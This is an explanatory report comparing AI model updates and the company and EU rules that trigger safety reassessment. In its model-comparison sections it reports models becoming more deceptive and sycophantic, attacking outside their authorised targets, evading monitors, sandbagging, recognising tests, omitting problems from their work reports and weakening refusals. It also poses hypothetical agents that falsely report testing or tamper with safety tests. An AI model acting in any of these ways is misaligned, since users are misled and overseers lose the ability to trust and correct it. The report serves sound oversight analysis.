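That decision can reasonably be defended because OpenAI had deliberately made the simulated conversations hard, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But as in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results from live use more weight than a warning from another source, and the pledge was meant for that kind of conflict. Self-harm isn't on the pledge's list of behaviour problems, though a company that would block a launch over personality would presumably block one over self-harm too. The card does not explain how large a decline would have been enough to change the decision.

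The August card also has no section on sycophancy. It covers some related behaviour, including emotional reliance, where compliance fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, and hallucinations, which fell by roughly 60%. OpenAI may have run the promised sycophancy test without publishing the result, but outsiders can't tell. On this evidence, the company has kept its promise to explain small updates much better than before, but its promise to block launches over behaviour remains hard to verify.

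### Successive versions compared

System cards let readers compare some later updates with the versions before them. The table includes one new generation, GPT-6 Astra, as an example of a sharp rise in capability. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, and the Mythos version has looser safeguards for approved organisations.

| Update | Capability | Behaviour | Published assessment |
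|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Top scores on a test of emotional intelligence | Deception rate 0.43 → 0.49; sycophancy 0.07 → 0.19 | Misuse safeguards, deception and sycophancy |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, launch → June 2026 | Not compared | Safer on most tests | Safety tests of each version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July → August 2026 | Roughly level | Not compared | Most capability tests, but none for AI self-improvement |
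| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 (July 2026) | Better at coding, computer use and long tasks | No new concerning properties | Broad, with risk judged partly against Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Sharp rise, to the Critical level in cybersecurity | Better aligned and harder to jailbreak, but also harder to monitor | Full |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Better at coding, maths and science | Misalignment risk rating rises from "very low" to "low" | Full |
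| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Rises to the High level in AI self-improvement | Similar on most tests, but omits more problems from its reports | Full, with outside testing |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Moderate gains | Misalignment risk rating stays at "low" | Full, with outside testing |

### Updates that made behaviour worse or better

Grok 4.1 is the clearest case in the table of behaviour getting worse, though there was almost nothing to compare it with. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, several weeks after the launch.

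For the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI measured two "concerning propensities", deception and sycophancy. It defined deception as how often the model knowingly makes false statements that it intends others to believe, and measured it with the 1,000 questions of the MASK test. xAI released Grok 4.1 in two forms, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers directly. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* compares both with Grok 4. The deception rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 in the reasoning form and to 0.46 in the direct form. Sycophancy rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in the reasoning form, and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* gives 0.23 for the direct form.

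If both models answered all 1,000 questions, chance alone would seldom produce a six-point difference in deception, but it could easily produce a three-point one. The increase in sycophancy is proportionally much larger and appears in both forms. Deception rose even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and found that this training reduced deception. The training may have offset only part of an increase that had another cause.

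xAI promoted the new model's empathy, and both forms took the top places on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. Greater warmth together with more sycophancy is the combination that Ibrahim and colleagues produced in the laboratory. Two released models can't show that one caused the other, though. That would take a version of Grok 4.1 without the training for empathy.

GPT-5.5 Instant moved mostly in the other direction. OpenAI updated it in May and June 2026 without changing its name, and the August card lists the three versions side by side. The figures are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

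| Test | Launch version | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

Some of these changes are large for a product whose name stayed the same, but part of the improvement only restored earlier performance. GPT-5.3 Instant, the earlier model in the card, had scored 81.2% on gore. The launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored considerably lower, and the two updates brought it back to about the old level. The scores may also exaggerate how much safer the model became in general, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Later versions are likely to improve on such cases because OpenAI knows about them and can train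 against them.

The tests cover behaviour that OpenAI has decided to prohibit, so a model could score 98.9% for emotional reliance and still praise a bad business plan as brilliant. The tests would not necessarily detect a change like the one in GPT-4o, where much of the problem was excessive praise and agreement.

### Updates that raised capability

GPT-6 Astra improved in ability and in most of the behaviour that OpenAI tested. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, attacked something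 outside the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose without being noticed, it could remain undetected. OpenAI stressed that it had told the model to evade its monitors in these tests. Most of Astra's behaviour scores improved, so an average of them would hide that it had become harder to monitor.

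GPT-6.2 Astra followed about two and a half months later, on 17 November 2026. Although the version number rose only from 6 to 6.2, it was the first model that OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the full range of severe risks and the safeguards, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like its predecessor on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and responded by adjusting when it refuses high-risk requests.

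Outside testers found a larger change before the launch. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received early access on 26 October and describes its results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One test checks whether a model will help someone evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. SecureBio ran it on a version without the separate software that blocks dangerous biology requests, so the test measured only the model's own refusals. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request under these conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

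The model's biological ability had hardly changed. It scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of virology knowledge and lower on two other biology tests. On the screening task, a version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8%, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Within biology, this pre-release version is therefore very close to a pure propensity delta. A developer who compared only the two models' biology skills would have seen small, mixed differences and no reason for concern.

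After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November, which refused every request. In the versions with full safeguards, the separate software had blocked every request throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection. The faulty version was never released to the public. Someone who saw only the final scores would not have known how much refusal behaviour had varied between versions made only days apart.

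Anthropic's recent updates also came with capability gains. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports advances in coding, knowledge work, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further gains in coding, reasoning and vision, and says that the new model completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Testers also found that it communicated more clearly, which is more a matter of behaviour than of capability.

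In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new model moderately more capable than the old one. He agrees with Anthropic that it did not cross the next biology threshold and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low. But he disputes the company's conclusion that 5.2 stayed below one of its autonomy thresholds, citing METR's estimate that AI has made research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Even when an update brings clear gains and is fully assessed, people can disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

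An assessment that looks full may still build on an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. For misalignment risk, however, Anthropic compared it with Fable 5, a more capable model that it had already judged to pose very low risk. Because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning behaviour, much of the earlier reasoning could carry over. Both findings were necessary, since a less capable model can still pose more risk if it behaves worse.

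### Do point releases mostly change behaviour?

The table does not support the claim that a small change in version number means a change in behaviour rather than capability. Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra all brought clear gains in capability, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached a capability level that no earlier OpenAI release had reached.

There is better support for the weaker claim that behaviour often changes noticeably between versions, sometimes for the worse. Grok 4.1 became more sycophantic, GPT-5.5 Instant became safer on most tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra became less forthcoming about problems in its work. Changes within a single update also went in different directions, so it is risky to assume that behaviour has stayed the same because the developer didn't intend to change it.

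It is harder to tell whether behaviour often changes *without* a change in capability. The nearest cases are the GPT-4o update and the May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI published no matching capability scores for any of them. xAI advertised gains in empathy and writing for Grok 4.1. Safety assessors do not usually worry about these abilities, but a better empathy score is still a kind of capability change. SecureBio's early version of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best-measured example, but it covers only one subject, and the model had become more capable in other areas.

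The available sample also over-represents bigger updates. In 2025, OpenAI published system cards for big new launches, and the GPT-4o change was not one of these launches. Minor adjustments of tone may be the most common point releases, and they have no public figures. The table can therefore show that some point releases raise capability a lot, but not what share of them do.

Some apparent comparisons fail because the developer changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version of MASK, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from the same developer under its later name, SpaceXAI, lists a version called MASK-Rectified. Results from a changed test cannot extend the series that runs from Grok 4 to 4.1 unless somebody also runs that test on the older models, even if the new test is better. By then xAI had begun to penalise harmful propensities directly in training, using another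 model to judge how serious the bad behaviour was, and a consistent series would have helped to show whether that worked.

OpenAI warns of the same problem and advises readers not to compare scores from separate cards, because it changes its policies, test questions and automated graders over time. Errors in test setup could also look like real differences between two versions. Almost three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly.

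The choice of reference model can leave a gap even when the tests are the same. OpenAI compared the capability of the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with that of the July version. Scores fell from 7.6% to 5.3% on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, and from 13.7% to 12.6% on a test of designing DNA sequences. Both were far below the levels that would have caused concern, 30% and 90% respectively. OpenAI skipped the tests for AI self-improvement because the two versions had similar results on several general tests of intelligence. It also skipped one of the three biology tests for the Critical level because the other two had already settled the outcome.

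For behaviour, however, OpenAI compared the August version with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. This comparison suits readers who want to know how ChatGPT changed, but the card has no measure of how GPT-5.6 Sol's own behaviour changed between July and August. OpenAI also measured behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capability at the highest. Because of these two choices, readers can't treat the capability and behaviour results as two changes in the same model.

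The same difficulty appears in the biology tests for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This comparison is useful evidence of what Mythos 5.2 can do, but it does not measure what the update changed because it does not include Mythos 5.1.

General descriptions and ratings also don't directly show whether a model's behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That approach covers the protections around the models, which can stay the same while the models' behaviour changes. Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk combine how a model tends to behave with how much damage it could do. A model with the same tendencies could therefore move from "very low" to "low" because it had become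 more capable, so the change in rating between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is not, by itself, evidence that the model behaved worse.

Even a fair comparison could be misleading if models recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and a new version suspects tests more readily, equal scores could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. Mowshowitz argues that the similar alignment scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra should worry people for this reason. The newer model showed more signs of test awareness, so the scores are weaker evidence that behaviour stayed the same, though they don't establish that it got worse.

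## Company rules that reassess an update when its capabilities rise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out how these developers decide whether an update needs a new safety assessment. The companies wrote them for severe risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, rather than everyday faults such as flattery. In all three, the main trigger is a rise in capability, but the companies differ in what they compare the update with.

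| Company | What it measures | What it compares the update with | What follows if the trigger is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | General ability, sometimes with quick tests of dangerous abilities | The last version to have a full assessment of dangerous abilities | A new assessment of those abilities |
| Anthropic (public models) | Whether the model is significantly more capable | Every model whose severe risks the company has analysed in public | A published analysis of the model's risks |
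| OpenAI | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Fixed danger levels | Tests and an internal review, then safeguards if the model has reached a level |

### Google DeepMind's two-part test

Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has identified. The routes involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added some lower levels for significant but not severe harm.

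Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google normally carries out a critical capability assessment, which measures how close the model is to these levels. A later version of the same model needs another one only if it meets two conditions:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

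To check the first condition after a post-training run, staff consider the new version's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. To check the second, they may run shortened versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the levels. Google gives no figure for a "meaningful" or "material" change, so the result depends on staff judgement.

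The second condition spares Google a full assessment when a gain has little to do with severe risk. For example, Google can release an update that writes better poetry if the quick tests show no progress towards a critical level. A small gain matters more in a model that is already close to a critical level. Google therefore sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels, to catch models that might reach one before their next assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards.

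Google compares each version with the last one that had a critical capability assessment, so that small gains spread over several updates are counted together. If five updates in a row each gain two points on a benchmark, the fifth is only two points above the fourth but ten points above the version that Google last assessed.

Google treats two versions as the same model, whatever their names, if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A heavily post-trained update with a new version number could therefore go through the two-part test instead of automatically getting a full assessment.

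### A less honest update under Google's test

Suppose Google retrains a coding assistant to sound more reassuring, and the share of tasks in which it falsely tells users it has tested its code rises from 2% to 10%. Its size and benchmark scores have not changed, and it is no better at biology or cyberattacks.

The update has no new ability, so it fails the first condition and does not need a new critical capability assessment. The second condition does not cover it either, because that condition applies only when an increase in capability weakens the safety justification. If Google had accepted the old version partly because that version reported honestly on its own work, the justification would now be weaker, but for a reason the test does not cover.

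Google might still act on the change, because it handles risks outside the framework under separate responsibility and safety practices. Those practices could well cover false reports about code, although the framework doesn't define what would trigger a review under them.

Under the framework, Google also considers a model's propensities, along with its capabilities and affordances, when identifying risks. It considers propensities again when deciding whether to accept the risks of models that have reached certain capability levels. A model reaches one of these levels, for stealth and situational awareness, when it can learn enough about its setting and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. Google may accept the risks of such a model if it is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it a material danger.

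For a model at that level, a rise in dishonesty is directly relevant to the reason for accepting the risk. Google promises to assess the remaining misalignment risk of these models periodically, but doesn't say how often. It says these assessments may take propensities into account, and it may also revise them after an incident. The less honest coding assistant could therefore get a new risk assessment when one is due or after an incident. These reassessments don't cover a model below all the levels, because Google accepts its severe risks on the basis of capability alone.

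Refusals are different because Google counts safety training as a safeguard. If an update answered weapons questions that its predecessor refused, as an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did in SecureBio's tests, the capability test would find nothing new. But Google requires a review of the remaining risk before any external release of a model that has reached a misuse level, and it also uses "model" for individual versions. On a natural reading, that review would cover the weakened refusals.

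### How Anthropic moved away from fixed triggers

Anthropic used to set fixed thresholds for reassessment. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both raises it fourfold.

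The time limit was previously three months. Anthropic extended it because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late and that the delay improved them.

One advantage of a time limit over a test of whether a model has improved is that nobody has to notice a change first. Six months of small improvements would lead to an assessment even if each had looked harmless. However, the assessment concerned dangerous capabilities, so a model that had become less honest but no more capable would probably have passed it.

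In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Later that month, it rewrote the whole policy.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to still be in force in early December. It requires Anthropic to publish an "off-cycle" analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", and version 3.4 contains neither of the old fixed triggers.

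Although a rise in capabilities triggers the reassessment, the resulting analysis can also cover behaviour. Anthropic's example is an account of how the new model's "capabilities and propensities" change the company's earlier analyses. A reassessment under Google's policy can also examine more than the kind of change that triggered it.

Because the rule compares a new model with *every* model already analysed, it also misses some large improvements over earlier models. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 but was no more capable overall than Fable 5, so by this measure it would not need an off-cycle analysis. This is reasonable for risks that depend on ability, because a company that has accepted a stronger model has less reason to worry about the abilities of a weaker one, but the comparison is a poor guide to how the weaker model will behave.

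### Internal models and Risk Reports

Anthropic's rule for models it uses internally depends on risk instead of capability. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly more risk than any model it has publicly analysed. The rule covers only risks from misalignment and automated research.

Suppose Anthropic retrains an internal coding agent, and the agent becomes no better at programming but more likely to tamper with safety tests. The change could make the agent significantly more dangerous and so trigger an analysis. If Anthropic released the same agent publicly, the rule for public models would not apply, because the agent is no more capable.

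The broader rule covers models that fewer people use because Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to be greatest in AI systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. These systems could interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

Anthropic covers the behaviour of its public models in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models available to the public on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication, and includes evaluations of capability and alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A change in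 behaviour could weaken the two claims about misalignment while the claim about abilities remained true.

If Anthropic released a less honest update the day after a report's coverage date, about seven months could pass before a report covered it, because the current report could appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that. A version that Anthropic released and withdrew between two coverage dates might not be in any report. Withdrawals can be that quick, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, so readers would often learn of a behaviour change much sooner. But under the policy, a drop in a public model's honesty does not by itself require an off-cycle analysis.

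### A threshold that no single update crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows another limit of comparing one version with another. A developer meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has reached, or is expected to reach, double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two years of that growth in a single year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

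*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended investor prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements can both be true because the system card concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

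In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July.

Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a full Risk Report if the report covers a model above this threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. It isn't obvious whether the November decision already triggers this requirement, because Anthropic based that decision on models it had not yet built.

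### OpenAI's tracked categories

OpenAI compares its models with fixed levels of danger. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an area of ability if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
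- Testers can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would not be possible in that form with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas meet the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
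| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

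OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, with warning levels set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for more thorough tests. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development.

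OpenAI's framework covers an updated model if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI gives the example of an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A fine-tuned version of a model below the High level ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have risen significantly.

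This means somebody must suspect an increase before running the tests that would measure it. Cheap general tests can give them a reason to. OpenAI relied on such tests when it skipped the self-improvement tests for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a dangerous skill could improve without changing general scores much, and then nobody would have a reason to look for it.

Fixed levels also make OpenAI's trigger less sensitive to some gains than Google's. A model that has already reached the High level in cybersecurity can become considerably better at cyberattacks without reaching Critical. If the existing safeguards report still covers the risk, OpenAI's rule may not require a new report. Under Google's test, the same gain would probably meet the first condition, so staff would then have to consider whether the gain undermined the safety justification.

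The less honest coding assistant would not meet OpenAI's capability trigger either, but two other provisions could apply. The first involves "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in full. Two of these, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards, explicitly include propensity. If a model has reached High in any tracked area, its safeguards must hold up against any such tendency that OpenAI has found. Under the second provision, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

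A change in honesty could provide that evidence. OpenAI may argue that a highly capable model is safe partly because it has shown few signs of deception, and an update that deceived users more often would weaken that argument. But OpenAI would have to be testing for deception to find out.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. Its Critical level, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in version 2, arguing that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

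Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that society would have to respond to persuasive AI, but thought OpenAI should still track it. Google still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it says the level is exploratory and the research behind it is at an early stage.

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. Keeping the persuasion category probably would not have stopped that release, because persuasion tests measure how well a model can change people's minds, and the problem with the update was that it agreed with what users already thought.

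### OpenAI's framework since 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. When it released a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

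The development of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a capability trigger can take effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and a few days of test results. On 18 August, it described stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin estimates the extra computing needed for the monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

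The trigger worked, but the rules for what should follow were incomplete. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The entry for Critical cyber ability called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI discussed the safeguards for Astra in a separate announcement, *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework.

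### Fixed limits at G42 and xAI

Some other developers also use fixed limits. G42 can set its limit at the benchmark scores of another organisation's model that has already been cleared. This takes little work because G42 can rely on somebody else's full assessment, but the other model's behaviour is no evidence of how G42's model behaves.

xAI's limit of one in two on the MASK honesty test applies to behaviour. Grok 4.1's reasoning form, whose rate had risen to 0.49, was just within it. A fixed limit shows whether a model is acceptable by the developer's standard, but it gives no warning that an update has moved most of the way towards the limit.

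### Why the companies start from capabilities

Google's main reason for reassessing an update when its capabilities rise is that severe harm requires certain abilities. It identifies the abilities a model would need for each route to harm, and treats a model without them as an acceptable risk because it should not be able to contribute substantially to that harm. A model that can't help make a biological weapon won't become a biological threat by turning dishonest, so there is no need to measure its honesty for that purpose. The argument depends on good elicitation, because poor testing can miss an ability the model has.

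OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limited capabilities had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, even without safeguards, in the risk areas it tracked. Measurability is one of its five criteria for choosing those areas. It also sets a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks get the most attention.

All three companies consider a model's behaviour once they can no longer rely on its lack of ability. Google considers propensities when it accepts the risk of models that reach its capability levels for misalignment and AI research, and OpenAI allows a record of little deception to form part of the case for a highly capable model. Anthropic, which describes the change most directly, recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage. It accepts that this argument may at first rest largely on what the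 systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add other evidence, including that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users.

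## Rules that also count changes in behaviour

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer might have to reassess a coding assistant if an update made it less honest, even if the assistant had gained no new abilities. The European Commission publishes the code in three chapters, and the one on safety and security sets out what the few developers with the most advanced models promise to do.

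Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole voluntary code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Developers who don't sign still have to obey the AI Act, but must find another way to show that they do.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

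### What a developer must do when it updates a model

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and explains in detail why the developer considers its systemic risks acceptable. (Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced models.) The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this safety justification would no longer hold.

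A developer can therefore decide for itself which changes in behaviour trigger a reassessment. The developer of the coding assistant might argue that staff can rely on the assistant's account of its own work only while it makes false claims about testing in no more than 5% of tasks. The update that raised the rate from 2% to 10% would then meet the developer's own condition for reassessment.

Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds in Measure 7.6:

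- One of the conditions that the developer named in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
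- New developments, such as much better tests, suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

A change in behaviour is thus an example of grounds for an update, just as a change in ability is. However, Samwald and colleagues don't define "material". Read literally, the example means that any material change in a propensity is enough, but it could also mean that the change must affect the reasons for accepting a systemic risk. The narrower reading is probably right, because the drafters ask readers to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to manage systemic risk. For example, a model that became much chattier would have changed materially in one sense, but this wouldn't affect a developer's reasons for accepting the risk of a cyberattack.

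If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. For the less honest assistant, the developer could probably reuse its biology tests and concentrate on whether the assistant might deceive the people overseeing it.

An update can also change behaviour by accident. The developer has still chosen to retrain the model, so the change is better read as deliberate. But the duty to reassess begins only when the developer has reasonable grounds to think the justification has weakened. If the code had existed in April 2025, OpenAI could have argued from its good test results that it had no such grounds until after it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A developer that learns of a problem later must update its report within a "reasonable"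 time, but the code does not set a number of days.

Light-touch evaluations are supposed to catch such problems earlier. Signatories promise to run these quick tests at trigger points throughout a model's life and to extend the assessment if the results call for it. The suggested trigger points include the passage of time, the amount of computing used in training, stages of development and the number of people with access. A developer can observe all of these without testing the model, so nobody has to suspect a change before testing for one. But each developer chooses its own trigger points, and the drafters don't specify which behaviours the tests should cover, so a developer could run them after every update and still miss flattery.

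Signatories also monitor their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback and supporting outside research on how the models behave. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how studying real use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

A developer must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, even if no one has noticed a problem. It can skip this update in three cases: the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. The second exception applies even if the model's behaviour has changed. If the older model stays on sale and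 has become less honest, the report on its successor may not describe that change. The developer would still have to update the older model's report if the change undermined the justification in that report.

### The propensities on the code's list

Appendix 1.3.2 contains ten propensities that developers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk:

1. Misalignment with human intent
2. Misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
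3. A tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. A tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure where information came from
5. Discriminatory bias
6. Unreliable performance
7. Lawlessness, meaning too little regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same situation, or for other people's legal interests
8. "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or "power-seeking"
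9. Colluding with other AI models or systems
10. Poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

The list is not exhaustive. It covers dishonesty fairly well but doesn't mention sycophancy. Confirming a user's false belief would count as misinformation, but praising a rash decision would count only if the developer classified it as some form of misalignment.

Refusal is not on the list either, because the drafters treat training a model to refuse certain requests as a safety mitigation. An update that materially weakened refusals would still require a new report if the developer had relied on them to justify the release.

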